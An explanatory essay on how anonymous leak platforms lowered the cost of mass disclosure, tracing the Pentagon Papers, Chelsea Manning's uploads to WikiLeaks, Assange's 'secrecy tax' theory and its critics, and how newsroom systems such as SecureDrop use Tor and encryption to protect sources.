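# Anonymous leak platforms and the falling cost of mass disclosure

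## What a mass leak used to cost, and what changed

A mass disclosure is the release of a whole archive or a complete file of secret material, rather than a few chosen documents. Many begin with an insider, someone whose job gives them authorised access to the material. Anonymous leak platforms are websites and software that let an insider send such an archive to a publisher without giving a name. WikiLeaks, which opened in 2006, made the idea famous, and many newspapers now run something similar. Insiders leaked archives before these platforms existed, but it took them far more work. The Pentagon Papers of 1971 are a useful baseline. The Intercept (2023) calls them the first mass leak of classified documents in modern American journalism.

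### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, commissioned a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. It ran to about 7,000 pages in 47 volumes. The Defense Department made only fifteen copies, according to *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019). Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who had written part of the study, could read a set at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank that worked for the Pentagon. By 1969 he had turned against the war, and he thought the study would turn the public against it too.

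On the evening of 1 October 1969, Daniel Ellsberg put a couple of volumes of the Pentagon Papers in his briefcase, waved to the guards and walked out. Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague, had a girlfriend who ran an advertising agency with a Xerox machine. Each page took several seconds, according to the trial history on the website Famous Trials, and the two men copied until 5:30 in the morning, when Ellsberg took the volumes back to his safe. They copied more the next night. Ellsberg's 13-year-old son helped on some trips, as The Forward's *Daniel Ellsberg's 13-Year-Old Son Helped Photocopy The Pentagon Papers* recounts, and his younger daughter cut the words "top secret" off a page.

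It is unclear how many nights the copying took. The agency's owner, Lynda Sinay, testified in *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo* that she saw between four and eight sessions over ten days or two weeks, but she was not always there. According to a New York Times oral history, which the NZ Herald reprinted in 2021, Ellsberg copied on many nights over eight months. At five seconds a page, one set needs only about ten hours of machine time, though he wanted several. Presumably the briefcase slowed him as much as the copier did, since he could take only a few volumes out of the building at a time.

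Finding someone to publish the study took longer. From November 1969 Ellsberg offered it to senators who opposed the war, first William Fulbright and later George McGovern, but neither would release it. He told NPR (2013) that he "wasted years" on official channels. In March 1971 he turned to Neil Sheehan, a New York Times reporter, who copied a set without Ellsberg's permission. The machines at the first copy shop broke down, and the owner of the second, a Navy veteran, was frightened by the classification markings until Sheehan won him over. The Times then spent about three months on the material, and by the end some 50 people were working in a suite of hotel rooms. Editors checked the documents against more than twenty books by former officials. The newspaper's outside lawyers advised against publishing and then refused to defend the newspaper. The first story appeared on 13 June 1971,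 about twenty months after Ellsberg's first trip with the briefcase.

At that point the government could still get a court to stop a newspaper from publishing. On 15 June, after the third instalment, a federal judge granted a temporary restraining order forbidding the Times to print more while the court considered the case. Kobrick notes that the civilian federal government had never before forbidden a publication in advance. But the order bound only the Times, and Ellsberg got a set to the Washington Post, which began its own series on 18 June. When the courts stopped the Post, he moved on to the Boston Globe, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch and others. The courts restrained four of the nineteen or twenty newspapers (accounts differ) that printed parts of the study. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not justified the restraints on the Times and the Post.

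In 1971 the Post's lawyers told the court that injunctions were already useless, but Ellsberg was more cautious. In "Going Underground", a chapter of his memoir *Secrets*, he writes that success depended on the FBI not finding his helpers and on the copies not running out. Every release came directly or indirectly from his boxes, and he sent off the last of them on the weekend before he surrendered. A raid on the right apartment in the first week would have left little in circulation beyond the sets held by two newspapers under court order and the one held by a senator who would not release it. Ellsberg also kept the volumes on peace negotiations from the press, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation dates the complete release of the study to 2011.

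Moving the paper copies took a small organisation. Portside's reprint of Eric Lichtblau's article *The Untold Story of the Pentagon Papers Co-Conspirators* describes about half a dozen volunteers, with students as runners, who arranged roughly a dozen handovers in three weeks. An editor from the Post flew to Boston, checked into a motel under a false name and collected two cardboard boxes of documents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The day in 1971 when the Inquirer defied the government* (2018) describes hotel switches and a code phrase, "ornithological papers", that led its correspondent to a closet.

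None of this kept Ellsberg's own name secret. By his own count, only a few dozen people had access to the study. RAND also logged who checked out secret documents, and he had already offered the papers to several politicians. The FBI suspected him within days, and on 16 June a journalist named him on a radio show. He had expected prison from the start. The charges carried up to 105 years, but the judge dismissed the case in May 1973 after it emerged that White House operatives had burgled his psychiatrist's office and that the FBI had illegally recorded his conversations. His helpers, who appeared on no access list, stayed anonymous longer. The first came forward, by choice, 46 years after the leak.

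### Six costs

Ellsberg's case contains six separate costs, and digital storage and networks bear on each of them differently.

- Copying: a thumb-sized drive holds the text of the Pentagon Papers thousands of times over, and a duplicate takes seconds and is as good as the original.
- Finding a publisher: anyone with a website can publish, so a refusal from one editor or senator no longer holds up the release, although someone still has to work out whether the material is genuine.
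- Handing over: an encrypted upload replaces the boxes, flights and go-betweens, and Chelsea Manning's uploads to WikiLeaks in 2010 ran to hundreds of thousands of files, a leak that Handley (2019), in *WikiLeaks set 21st century model for cyber-leak journalism*, considers impossible in the days of faxes and printers.
- Spreading: every reader can make a perfect copy for the next one, so the supply does not run out and a court has no short list of holders to restrain.
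- The risk of being identified: encryption can hide a sender, but office computers can also record who opened, copied or printed a file, in much finer detail than RAND's log.
- The punishment: technology leaves the sentence alone and changes only the chance that a court gets to impose one.

Economists multiply the probability of conviction by the severity of the sentence to get an expected penalty. *Can Technology Prevent Leaks* (2015), an essay by a law professor at Syracuse University, called that figure "vanishingly small" and in many instances too small to deter. This may well have been true of leaks in general, many of which consist of a few words to a reporter. It applies less to someone who releases an entire archive, because an archive gives investigators much more evidence and prosecutors more reason to pursue the case.

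### Some technical ideas

Public-key encryption lets two people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a shared key. The recipient makes a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. RSA, one widely used version, works with remainders. In a toy example, the recipient multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33, and publishes 33 together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a source computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private exponent, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Real keys commonly use products of more than 600 digits, far longer than any such product that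 has been publicly factored. A newspaper can therefore post its public key online and receive an encrypted file from a stranger.

Encrypting a message does not hide who sent it. That information is metadata, which is data about a file or message, such as its sender, when it was sent, and from which device. Metadata existed before the internet. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, FBI agents in 1971 secretly went through the credit card, phone, airline and hotel records of Ben Bagdikian, the Post editor who had flown to Boston.

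Tor is a network that hides one important piece of metadata, the link between a visitor and a website. The visitor's software picks a route through several volunteer computers, usually three, and wraps the message in a layer of encryption for each. Each computer removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the rest. The first computer has the visitor's address and the last has the destination's, but none has both. An onion service is a site reachable only through Tor. The visitor's software and the server each build a route to a meeting point inside the network, which hides each one's location from the other.

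A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is always 64 characters long, whatever the file's size, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. As far as anyone knows, finding two files with the same hash is infeasible. If a publisher posts the hash of an archive, anyone can check a copy against it, wherever the copy came from. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the publisher computed the hash, but it doesn't show that the contents are true.

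The anonymity set is the group of people who, on the available evidence, could each have been the source. If all are equally likely, a random accusation has a one in 10,000 chance of being right in a group of 10,000, but a one in five chance in a group of five. Each new fact, such as who was on shift or who had complained before, shrinks the group. Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Snitches Get Stitches*, reviewed whistleblowing cases and found that the set is usually a handful of people who knew what was going on, and sometimes just one. Encryption doesn't do much to protect a source in a group that small. They add that using Tor can shrink the set further if an employer watches the network, since few colleagues are likely to be using it.

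Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's code, they are enough to run it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That is thousands of times the text of the Pentagon Papers, but it still fits on a cheap portable drive. Although a tenth of the Pentagon Papers made front pages, a tenth of a weights file is close to useless, so a leak of weights achieves little unless it is a mass disclosure.

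### The half-life of secrets

If most of these costs have fallen, secrets should come out sooner. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who had served on President Obama's surveillance review group, made that case in a 2015 policy paper, *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*. He argued that secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years are now much more prone to leak. Those periods come from the American classification rules, which require agencies to declassify documents after 25 years unless an exception applies, with stricter rules at 50.

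The half-life of secrets, a metaphor from radioactivity, is the time it takes for half of a stock of secrets to come out. If the half-life is h years, the share still secret after t years is 2^(−t/h). With a half-life of 25 years, 87% of secrets survive their first five years. With a half-life of five years, half survive that long, and about 3% last 25 years. These numbers are illustrative, since Swire did not measure a half-life.

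Swire gave three reasons in a preview of the paper for Just Security, a law and policy site. The first is computing and the internet. Newspapers used to be gatekeepers that a government could sue or persuade, as when the Times held its story on warrantless wiretapping from before the 2004 election until December 2005. WikiLeaks showed that files can reach the public without newspapers. Outsiders can also piece secrets together, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites.

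The second reason is that agencies entrust secrets to contractors who move from job to job, and to technologists who often dislike secrecy. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked National Security Agency files in 2013. Nobody Swire met in the intelligence community called him a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that over 90% of its employees would.

Swire's third reason applies only to signals intelligence, the interception of communications. During the Cold War, agencies listened from posts outside the territory they spied on and left few traces. They now break into the same phones and software that ordinary citizens use, which gives targets something to detect and insiders a new reason to object. The messages they intercept also pass through young companies with no history of keeping government secrets. Instagram, for example, had 30 million users and 13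 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012.

Swire concluded that officials should apply a "front-page test" by asking how a secret programme would look in the newspaper, because they will probably have to defend it there while still in office.

Swire's argument seems right about the direction of change, but nobody knows how large the change is. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so a list of spectacular leaks cannot yield a rate. In Swire's lead example, hackers stole personnel records on 22 million people from the US government in 2015, which is different from publishing them. The 90% figure is one executive's impression. The Pentagon Papers reached the public within about two and a half years of being finished, even though they were on paper and every gatekeeper was in place. The older documents inside them are better evidence for Swire. General Maxwell Taylor secretly recommended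 sending ground combat troops to Vietnam in 1961, and he was still denying it on television in the last week of June 1971, days before the Times printed the cables.

### Chronology

- 1996: Cryptome, a website that publishes secret and suppressed documents
- 2006: WikiLeaks
- 2010: Manning's uploads to WikiLeaks
- 2013: Snowden's disclosures; SecureDrop, free submission software for newsrooms
- 2016: the Panama Papers, from the files of an offshore law firm
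- 2018: Distributed Denial of Secrets, a successor to WikiLeaks in publishing leaked archives
- 2023: the weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on the forum 4chan
- 2025: Secure Messaging, a way for sources to reach reporters through the Guardian's ordinary news app

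## WikiLeaks and the Chelsea Manning disclosures

In early 2010, Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent WikiLeaks several hundred thousand secret documents. She worked alone and did much of the copying during her normal shifts. The leak is unusually well documented because Manning, then known as Bradley, described it step by step at her court-martial. Her account exists both as an official text, Manning's *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry* (2013), and as a journalist's courtroom record, O'Brien's *Transcript* (2013).

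### What WikiLeaks offered in 2010

Julian Assange, an Australian programmer, founded WikiLeaks with a small group in 2006. It described itself as "an uncensorable system for untraceable mass document leaking". Before Manning's disclosures, it had published evidence of corruption in Kenya and a list of the biggest debtors of a collapsed Icelandic bank.

Sources could upload files to WikiLeaks through a form on its website, which they could reach through Tor. WikiLeaks called this a "high security anonymous drop box" and said that it accepted anonymous sources but did not solicit them.

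The organisation tried not to learn who its sources were. "We never know the source of the leak," Assange told journalists in London in July 2010, as Satter reported in *WikiLeaks* (2010). An editor who doesn't know a name can't give it up to a court or a spy agency. But an unknown source can't vouch for a document. Assange said former soldiers and intelligence workers in his network could judge whether military files were genuine. In his experience complete forgeries were rare, and he worried more about real documents with a few subtle changes.

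WikiLeaks also spread its servers across several countries. International Business Times' *How Wikileaks uses technology to protect anonymity of whistle-blowers* lists Sweden, Iceland and Belgium, and describes the organisation switching between them when a crackdown threatened. The arrangement had already survived a legal challenge in February 2008, when the Swiss bank Julius Baer got an American court to shut the site's US address over leaked banking records. The address came back two weeks later, after the court lifted its order, and the bank dropped the case.

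WikiLeaks published source documents alongside its own stories so that readers could check the stories against them. It wanted the archive itself to be public, whereas the New York Times had printed only part of the Pentagon Papers in 1971.

*Wikileaks.org* (Horvath, 2008), a secret US Army counterintelligence report, concluded that the site's weak point was trust. Insiders used the site because they believed they would stay anonymous, so identifying and prosecuting a few of them might deter the rest. Horvath also expected that forensic work on military networks could show which computers someone had used to download a leaked document. Manning read the report several times in late 2009 and early 2010, and later leaked it.

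### Copying the files

Manning's job gave her unlimited access to two databases of "significant activity" reports, one for Iraq and one for Afghanistan. Each report was a short field entry about an event such as a roadside bomb or a firefight. The network at her base outside Baghdad was slow and her computers kept crashing, so she saved copies of the reports on rewritable CDs. She could export a month of data at a time while doing other work, and each database took about a week. After compression, both databases fit on one disc.

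Manning left the labelled discs in a conference room, where anyone in her section could use them. On 8 January 2010 she put one in the cargo pocket of her uniform, took it to her living quarters and copied it onto her own laptop. She returned the disc at the start of her next shift. Before going on leave, she moved the files to the memory card of her digital camera.

Ellsberg needed many nights to copy 7,000 pages on a borrowed Xerox machine, while Manning removed nearly half a million reports in one trip. She told the court that she had made the discs only as backups and decided later to release them. Only her own testimony supports that claim, which helped her case. The rest is easier to confirm because investigators later found the memory card. HeraldNet's *Private in WikiLeaks case said leak would lift 'fog of war'* reports a digital-crimes investigator's testimony that it held almost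 500,000 battlefield reports.

### Two phone calls and an upload

Manning tried the Washington Post and the New York Times before WikiLeaks. On leave in Maryland in late January, she called the Post and spoke for about five minutes to a woman who said she was a reporter. The woman said the Post might be interested, but senior editors would have to see the material first. Manning didn't think the woman took her seriously. She then called the New York Times and left a message on its news tip line with her Skype number and email address. Nobody called back. She also considered going to the office of Politico, a political news site, but a blizzard kept her at her aunt's house.

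Chelsea Manning joined a WikiLeaks chat room and wrote that she had information about the true costs of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Someone posted a link to the submission form. On 3 February 2010, she opened the form through Tor and uploaded a set of military reports from each war.

Manning attached a short note she had originally drafted for the Post. It called the reports "possibly one of the more significant documents of our time" and suggested that the recipients hold them for a while to work out how to release so much data and protect the source. The suggested delay is 90 to 180 days in the official text, but O'Brien heard 90 to 100.

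Manning flew back to Iraq on 11 February without knowing whether anyone had received the files. A few days later she found a two-page diplomatic cable from Reykjavik about Iceland's banking dispute with Britain and the Netherlands. She thought the two larger countries were bullying Iceland, and uploaded the cable through the same form. By her account WikiLeaks published it within hours, "proving that the form worked and that they must have received" the war reports.

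The publication of the Reykjavik cable seems to have been a turning point. Manning had also saved a 2007 video of an American helicopter crew in Baghdad killing a group of people, including two Reuters employees. Reuters had asked the military for the footage under freedom of information law but had not received it. Manning had planned to take a copy to Reuters' London office after her tour ended that summer. After the cable appeared, she changed her mind and uploaded the video to WikiLeaks on about 21 February.

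Manning then made several more uploads. In early March she sent files on 15 people whom the Iraqi police had detained for printing what turned out to be a scholarly critique of the prime minister. Her contact at WikiLeaks said that the organisation needed more to confirm the story, and it never published the files. So WikiLeaks turned some material down, although Horvath had described it in 2008 as a site with no editorial review.

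A few days later Manning sent assessments of detainees at the American prison in Guantánamo Bay. The largest set after the war reports was diplomatic cables from a State Department database. From 28 March to 9 April she ran Wget, a free program that downloads a list of files automatically, in the background while she worked. It collected about 250,000 cables, or roughly 19,000 a day.

By this time Manning was no longer fully anonymous. She was chatting almost daily with someone at WikiLeaks, whom she took to be Assange, his colleague Daniel Schmidt or somebody acting for them. They never exchanged names, but her contact knew that one person had sent most of the material, and WikiLeaks had set aside a folder on its server for her. WikiLeaks thus knew a great deal about her, though Assange's remark about never knowing the source may have been literally true.

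| Material | Size | Manning sent it | WikiLeaks published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik cable | One cable | Mid-February 2010 | Within hours, by Manning's account |
| Baghdad helicopter footage | One video | About 21 February 2010 | 5 April 2010 |
| Afghan war reports | About 91,000 | 3 February 2010 | 25 July 2010, with about 15,000 held back |
| Iraq war reports | About 392,000 | 3 February 2010 | 22 October 2010 |
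| Diplomatic cables | About 251,000 | 10 April 2010 | From 28 November 2010 |
| Guantánamo assessments | More than 700 | 8 March 2010 | From April 2011 |

The Afghan reports came out 172 days after Manning uploaded them, and the Iraq reports after 261 days. The New York Times had taken about three months to publish the Pentagon Papers. Digital tools made copying and sending files almost free, but people still had to read them, and there were far more to read. WikiLeaks shared this work with The Guardian, Der Spiegel and the Times. Manning had earlier tried to offer the documents to the Times by phone.

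### How the Army found her

On paper, Manning was one of a very large number of possible sources. Thousands of people used the database of war reports, and thousands more across the government could open the cables. No public evidence suggests that investigators had singled her out before late May 2010.

Manning revealed herself as the source by confiding in a stranger. On 8 May, after an altercation, her superiors removed her from the secure room where she worked. About two weeks later she began chatting online with Adrian Lamo, a hacker who had pleaded guilty in 2004 to breaking into the New York Times's network. Lamo told her he was a journalist and a minister, and that she could treat the conversation as an interview or a confession. She described the leak in detail. Open Letters Monthly's *Splendide Mendax* quotes her hope for "worldwide discussion, debates, and reforms" and her worry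 that she was "just young, naïve, and stupid". Lamo had someone inform the Army, and agents arrested her in Iraq on 27 May.

Investigators followed up on the tip and built a case from forensic evidence. Besides the memory card, they found chat logs and traces of the downloads on computers Manning had used. A military prosecutor later called the case the largest cybersecurity investigation in the Army's history, according to Courthouse News.

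The Army would probably have caught Manning without Lamo, though perhaps not for some time. She had been searching for WikiLeaks on the classified network since late 2009, and had used one workstation to download a quarter of a million cables in under two weeks. When a supervisor doubted that the helicopter video was real, Manning emailed the supervisor a link to the military's copy for comparison. The Army could investigate all of this without breaking Tor, because the evidence was on its own network and in its own email. Manning's anonymity protected her well from anyone watching the internet, but much less from her employer and not at all from someone she chose to tell.

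### Trial and sentence

The Army charged Manning with 22 offences. The most serious was aiding the enemy, which can carry the death penalty, although prosecutors did not seek it. She spent July 2010 to April 2011 in a Marine Corps jail at Quantico, Virginia, in conditions that The Black Vault describes as de facto solitary confinement.

In February 2013 Manning pleaded guilty to ten lesser offences. An appeals court opinion, quoted in Global Military Justice Reform's *The President's commutation power and the Manning case* (2018), lists only three convictions that matched her pleas. Prosecutors went on to prove more serious versions of the other offences she had admitted. MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014) reports that the judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her of six violations of the Espionage Act and 14 other offences. On 21 August 2013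 the judge sentenced her to 35 years.

President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and Manning left prison that May after seven years in custody. A commutation shortens a sentence without cancelling the conviction, so her appeal went ahead. The Army's appeals court rejected it in May 2018. The court ruled that the Espionage Act is neither too broad nor too vague and that Manning had no First Amendment right to disclose the files, according to a summary in the Knight Institute's *Military Appellate Ct. Op., United States v. Manning* (2018).

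Manning's treatment fits Horvath's 2008 advice to the Army that punishing a leaker might deter others. It is hard to say whether it did. Edward Snowden contacted journalists while Manning was awaiting trial, and he gave his files to them instead of WikiLeaks.

### What harm did the files do?

When the Afghan reports came out, Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "real potential threat" to American lives. One reason for alarm was that some of the reports named Afghans who had cooperated with American forces. In August 2010 Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, wrote to the Senate that a review had so far found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised, but that the named Afghans could be in danger.

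Three years later, Brigadier General Robert Carr, who had led the Pentagon's review, testified for the government at Manning's sentencing. He said the Taliban claimed to have killed one Afghan because of the leak. Under questioning he conceded that the man's name was not in the released files, and the judge disregarded the claim. Carr could not point to anyone else killed because of the leak.

Rear Admiral Kevin Donegan testified that commanders in Afghanistan had to find and warn people whom the files put at risk, in some cases entire villages. According to Courthouse News, the order went out in 2010, the final report came back in May 2011, and the number of people involved was classified. The same testimony indicated that the leak had compromised no "human intelligence" sources, whom the military usually lists by number in a different database from the one Manning released. Donegan agreed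 in principle, but pointed out that people could be in danger without being formal sources.

No death has been traced to the leak, which is good evidence, though not proof, that it did not lead to many killings. The Taliban killed many suspected collaborators and seldom explained why they chose them, and the warnings may have saved some people. But the Pentagon assigned a large team to look for such deaths and had a strong incentive to present one in court. If the leak had led to dozens of killings, the team would probably have found at least one.

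Other kinds of harm are harder to trace. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Satter that a Russian intelligence chief would have his best English speakers read every document to learn how good the Americans were. Osama bin Laden asked an associate for the leaked war reports, and American forces found some of them in his compound. The US ambassador to Mexico resigned in 2011 over leaked cables in which he criticized the Mexican army. Later that year, an Ethiopian journalist fled his country after the release of unredacted cables, one of which named him.

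The government's case was weaker on the Guantánamo assessments, which ranked each prisoner's threat level and intelligence value. According to Courthouse News, two government witnesses acknowledged that much of the information was already public and that they had not considered this when judging whether the assessments were properly secret. They argued that showing what the government knew about each man could itself be damaging.

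### What good did they do?

Manning hoped the war reports would start a debate about counterinsurgency. They received enormous coverage, but it is hard to find a change in American policy in either war that resulted from it.

The files had more definite benefits as records. Iraq Body Count, a group that tallies civilian deaths, estimated that the Iraq reports contained about 15,000 civilian deaths not previously made public. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights drew on the cables when it ruled in favour of Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen whom Macedonia had mistakenly seized and handed to the CIA. Reuters finally learned how its two employees had died.

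These uses depended on WikiLeaks releasing whole archives. Nobody could have counted the dead from a few selected reports, and an editor in 2010 had no way to know which cable a court would want two years later. Most of the risk to Afghan civilians also came from the size of the release, since nobody had read all 91,000 reports closely enough to remove every name. Manning believed that the war reports lost their sensitivity within days, but she was less sure about the cables. She told the court that they were the only documents she was "not absolutely certain couldn't harm the United States". She could not read all quarter of a million of them either, so she relied on a marking that the State Department used for cables suitable for wide distribution.

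### Assange's theory of the secrecy tax

Assange thought leaks could make an unjust organisation less able to think, a more ambitious aim than exposing it to the public, as others hoped to do. He set out this idea in two essays, *State and Terrorist Conspiracies* and *Conspiracy as Governance*, and a blog post, all from November and December 2006.

Assange pictures a conspiracy as nails hammered into a board, with twine looped between them. The nails are conspirators and the twine is communication. The thickness, or weight, of the twine between two nails represents how much important information passes between those two people. If w(i, j) is the weight of the link between persons i and j, then the sum of w(i, j) over every pair is what Assange calls total conspiratorial power.

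For example, six officials who all talk freely to one another have 15 links between them, so their power is 15 if each link has a weight of one. If they split into two groups of three that no longer communicate, each group has three links and the total falls to six. All six officials remain, but together they have lost 60% of their ability to share information and plan.

Assange thought leaks would lead conspirators to cut the links between them, which assassins and police try to cut from outside. In the blog post, which History of Information's *Wikileaks Manifesto* dates to 31 December 2006, he argues that leaks make the leaders of a secretive organisation afraid of their own staff, so they write less down and tell fewer people. This "secrecy tax" slows the organisation's thinking and makes it less able to adapt. He adds that unjust organisations suffer disproportionately "in a world where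 leaking is easy" because they have more to hide and more enemies waiting for them to make a mistake.

Assange claims that leaks cause organisations to restrict their internal communication, which makes them less competent. He also claims that unjust organisations are affected most. He calls this second effect "nonlinear" but offers no equation or data for it.

Overland's *'Open-eyed conspiracy his time doth take'* credits Assange's essays with a new way of thinking about repressive governments, in terms of how they control and share information rather than their monopoly on violence.

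### The critics

The most thorough criticism came from the political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that digital leaks lead a state to avoid leaving records, but not to stop communicating. Murderous governments have often operated without a paper trail, which is one reason genocide is so hard to prosecute. The Bosnian Serb army left few written orders for its campaign of rape, so prosecutors had to infer its intent from witness testimony. If she is right, mass leaks would do the most damage to the parts of government that document what they do.

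Assange's partial answer is that giving up written records is itself a form of the secrecy tax, because a large organisation is harder to run by word of mouth. Carpenter allows that abuses without a bureaucracy are probably less efficient, but she cites Rwanda, where killers with little technology murdered people at a faster daily rate than the SS had.

She also objected that Assange's model fits any group. It would apply to Human Rights Watch, to a family that keeps its quarrels private, and to WikiLeaks itself, which does not disclose its sources or finances. Assange defines a conspiracy as a secret plan to do harm, but his mathematical model does not measure harm.

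A post on Philosophical Disquisitions, working from another philosopher's summary of the essays, asked whether closed networks are bad. A union negotiating over pay needs to hide from the employer how long its members can afford to strike. A government negotiating a treaty for its citizens has to hide its strategy even from them, because it can't tell millions of people without the other side finding out. Yet citizens who don't know what their government is doing can't tell whether it is serving them. The post does not claim to resolve this dilemma. It also warns that a network fighting for its own survival may answer leaks with repression.

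A simpler problem with the second claim is that the tax affects an organisation only if somebody leaks from it, and insiders leak more readily where they expect to be tried than where they expect to be killed. According to Horvath, the WikiLeaks founders mainly intended to expose corrupt companies and repressive governments in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and the former Soviet countries. But their largest releases came from the United States. *No More Secrets*, from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, was already sarcastic about where WikiLeaks had been getting its material.

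### What the US government did next

The American reaction to Manning's disclosures is the closest thing to a test of Assange's theory, and it supports the first claim quite well. After the attacks of September 2001, investigators blamed agencies for failing to share information, and the government widened access to its databases in response. In December 2009 a captain in Manning's unit emailed the analysts a link to the State Department's cables and told them to use the cables in their work.

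In November 2010 the State Department cut that database off from the military's secret network. The next month the Pentagon restricted discs and other removable media on the network. In January 2011 the White House budget office sent agencies a checklist that included a question about whether they measured employees' "despondence and grumpiness" as a sign of waning trustworthiness. An executive order that October created a national task force on insider threats.

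An honest analyst in Baghdad now had a harder time finding out what diplomats thought of an Iraqi politician, which illustrated Assange's argument well.

It is much less clear that the government became worse at its job. Nobody has a measure of how well a government makes decisions, but one crude indicator is how much agencies spend on protecting classified information. Excluding the intelligence agencies, the US Information Security Oversight Office put this spending at about $10.2 billion in 2010, $11.4 billion in 2011 and less than $10 billion in 2012. That pattern doesn't suggest a government increasingly paralyzed by secrecy. The new controls were not especially effective either, since Snowden copied a large number of NSA files in 2012 and 2013.

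Manning's leak counts against the second claim. Manning could reach only the cables that the State Department had marked for wide sharing. The department's most sensitive messages carried a different marking and went only to named recipients, so they were never in the database, and neither were records of the CIA's most secret programmes. The leak therefore harmed an agency because it had written frank reports and let colleagues read them, while largely sparing the people who had restricted access to their secrets. If officials drew a lesson from this, it was presumably to share less.

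In late 2010, a group of WikiLeaks staff who had fallen out with Assange left and took control of the submission system (Fortune, 2015). WikiLeaks kept publishing and promised a replacement soon, but until 2015 it had no working version of the form that Manning had used. By then, programmers had written free alternatives that any newspaper could run itself.

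## How newsroom submission systems hide a source

The best known of these alternatives is SecureDrop. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to SecureDrop* (2016), a study from Columbia University's Tow Center, traces it to Kevin Poulsen, an editor at Wired magazine. Poulsen was bothered that WikiLeaks had built a usable channel for leakers and journalists had not, so he asked the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz to help him build one. Swartz finished the first version in December 2012, a month before his death, and The New Yorker launched it the following May. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit, has maintained it since October 2013.

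WikiLeaks was an intermediary between sources and newspapers. Each newspaper that uses SecureDrop runs its own copy and decides what to publish, so a source still has to interest an editor.

### One submission, from source to reporter

Suppose a government official wants to send a newspaper a confidential report. She opens the newspaper's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser, which sends all its traffic through Tor. The page is an onion service, so the newspaper's server never receives her internet address. Someone watching her connection can see that she is using Tor, but not which site she is visiting. When she closes the browser, it deletes its record of the session.

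The site gives her a codename of seven random words, which serves as both username and password. She supplies no email address or phone number, so the codename is the only thing that connects her to the submission. The SecureDrop engineer Cory Myers explained in *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025) that the words come from a list of about 7,000, which allows 7,000⁷, or roughly 8 × 10²⁶, codenames. A random string of 15 letters and digits is about as hard to guess, but few people could memorise one.

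When a source uploads a file, the server encrypts it with the newspaper's public key as it arrives. The newspaper keeps the private key elsewhere, so someone who later seizes the server cannot read the files. According to SecureDrop's documentation, the software does not record the source's IP address, browser or operating system. It stores the date and time of the source's latest message and replaces them when the source sends another.

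A journalist collects the report on a dedicated laptop, the SecureDrop Workstation, which runs Qubes, an operating system that divides one computer into isolated compartments. One compartment connects to the server, and the journalist opens the report in another that has no internet access. This isolation protects the newspaper from malicious submissions, since anyone can send it a file. SecureDrop's *Working with Documents* warns that the system does not scan for or remove malware. On an ordinary computer, a malicious PDF could alert its sender that someone had opened it, or copy other sources' files.

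For most of SecureDrop's history, journalists isolated submitted files on a second computer that never went online. They downloaded the encrypted files on one machine and carried them by hand to the offline one. SecureDrop Workstation, which left its pilot stage in 2024, handles both the downloading and the isolation on one laptop.

The journalist can print the report, export it or write a reply. The reply stays on the server until the official logs in again with her codename, and the newspaper has no way to tell her it is there. If a source never logs in again, the journalist loses contact with her, which is one reason many journalists try to move the conversation to another encrypted channel early on.

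### Why the newsroom has to own the servers

A SecureDrop installation has two servers. One runs the site, and the other monitors it and emails an alert if something goes wrong. The newspaper has to own both and keep them on its premises, mostly for legal reasons.

If a source emails a reporter through a commercial provider, investigators can secretly demand the records from the provider, and the newspaper cannot challenge a demand it does not know about. When the only records are on a server in the newsroom, investigators have to serve their order on the newspaper, which can challenge it in court. Even if the newspaper loses, the server should contain little that identifies anyone.

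Trevor Timm, a co-founder of the foundation, told Columbia Journalism Review that SecureDrop is "almost as much a legal tool" as a technical one. In his account, American journalists since the 1970s had won protection for their sources by refusing to testify and accepting jail if necessary. Electronic records made refusing much less useful because prosecutors could identify a source without the reporter's help, and SecureDrop is meant to make it effective again.

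The argument depends heavily on the courts, because where police can easily search a newsroom, a server in the building may just be easier to find. Myers therefore wants stronger technical protection, particularly for newsrooms outside the United States, which lack the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

Ownership also means that two newspapers cannot share one SecureDrop installation, because a court order could go to whoever operated it without the other newspaper knowing. In 2016 fifteen Dutch news organisations jointly supported PubLeaks, a version of GlobaLeaks, which is another free system that works with Tor. Columbia Journalism Review judged GlobaLeaks considerably easier to install than SecureDrop, but found no news organisation in the United States, Canada or Britain using it at the time. For a small newsroom with no technical staff, sharing a system may well be better than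 having none.

### Cost, reach and upload limit

SecureDrop is free, and the recommended hardware costs $2,200 to $2,400, which is not much for a newspaper. Staff time is the larger burden. According to SecureDrop's documentation, a newsroom needs an administrator who knows Linux, about a week to set up and test the system, and at least a day to train each group of journalists. After that, somebody has to keep checking the inbox.

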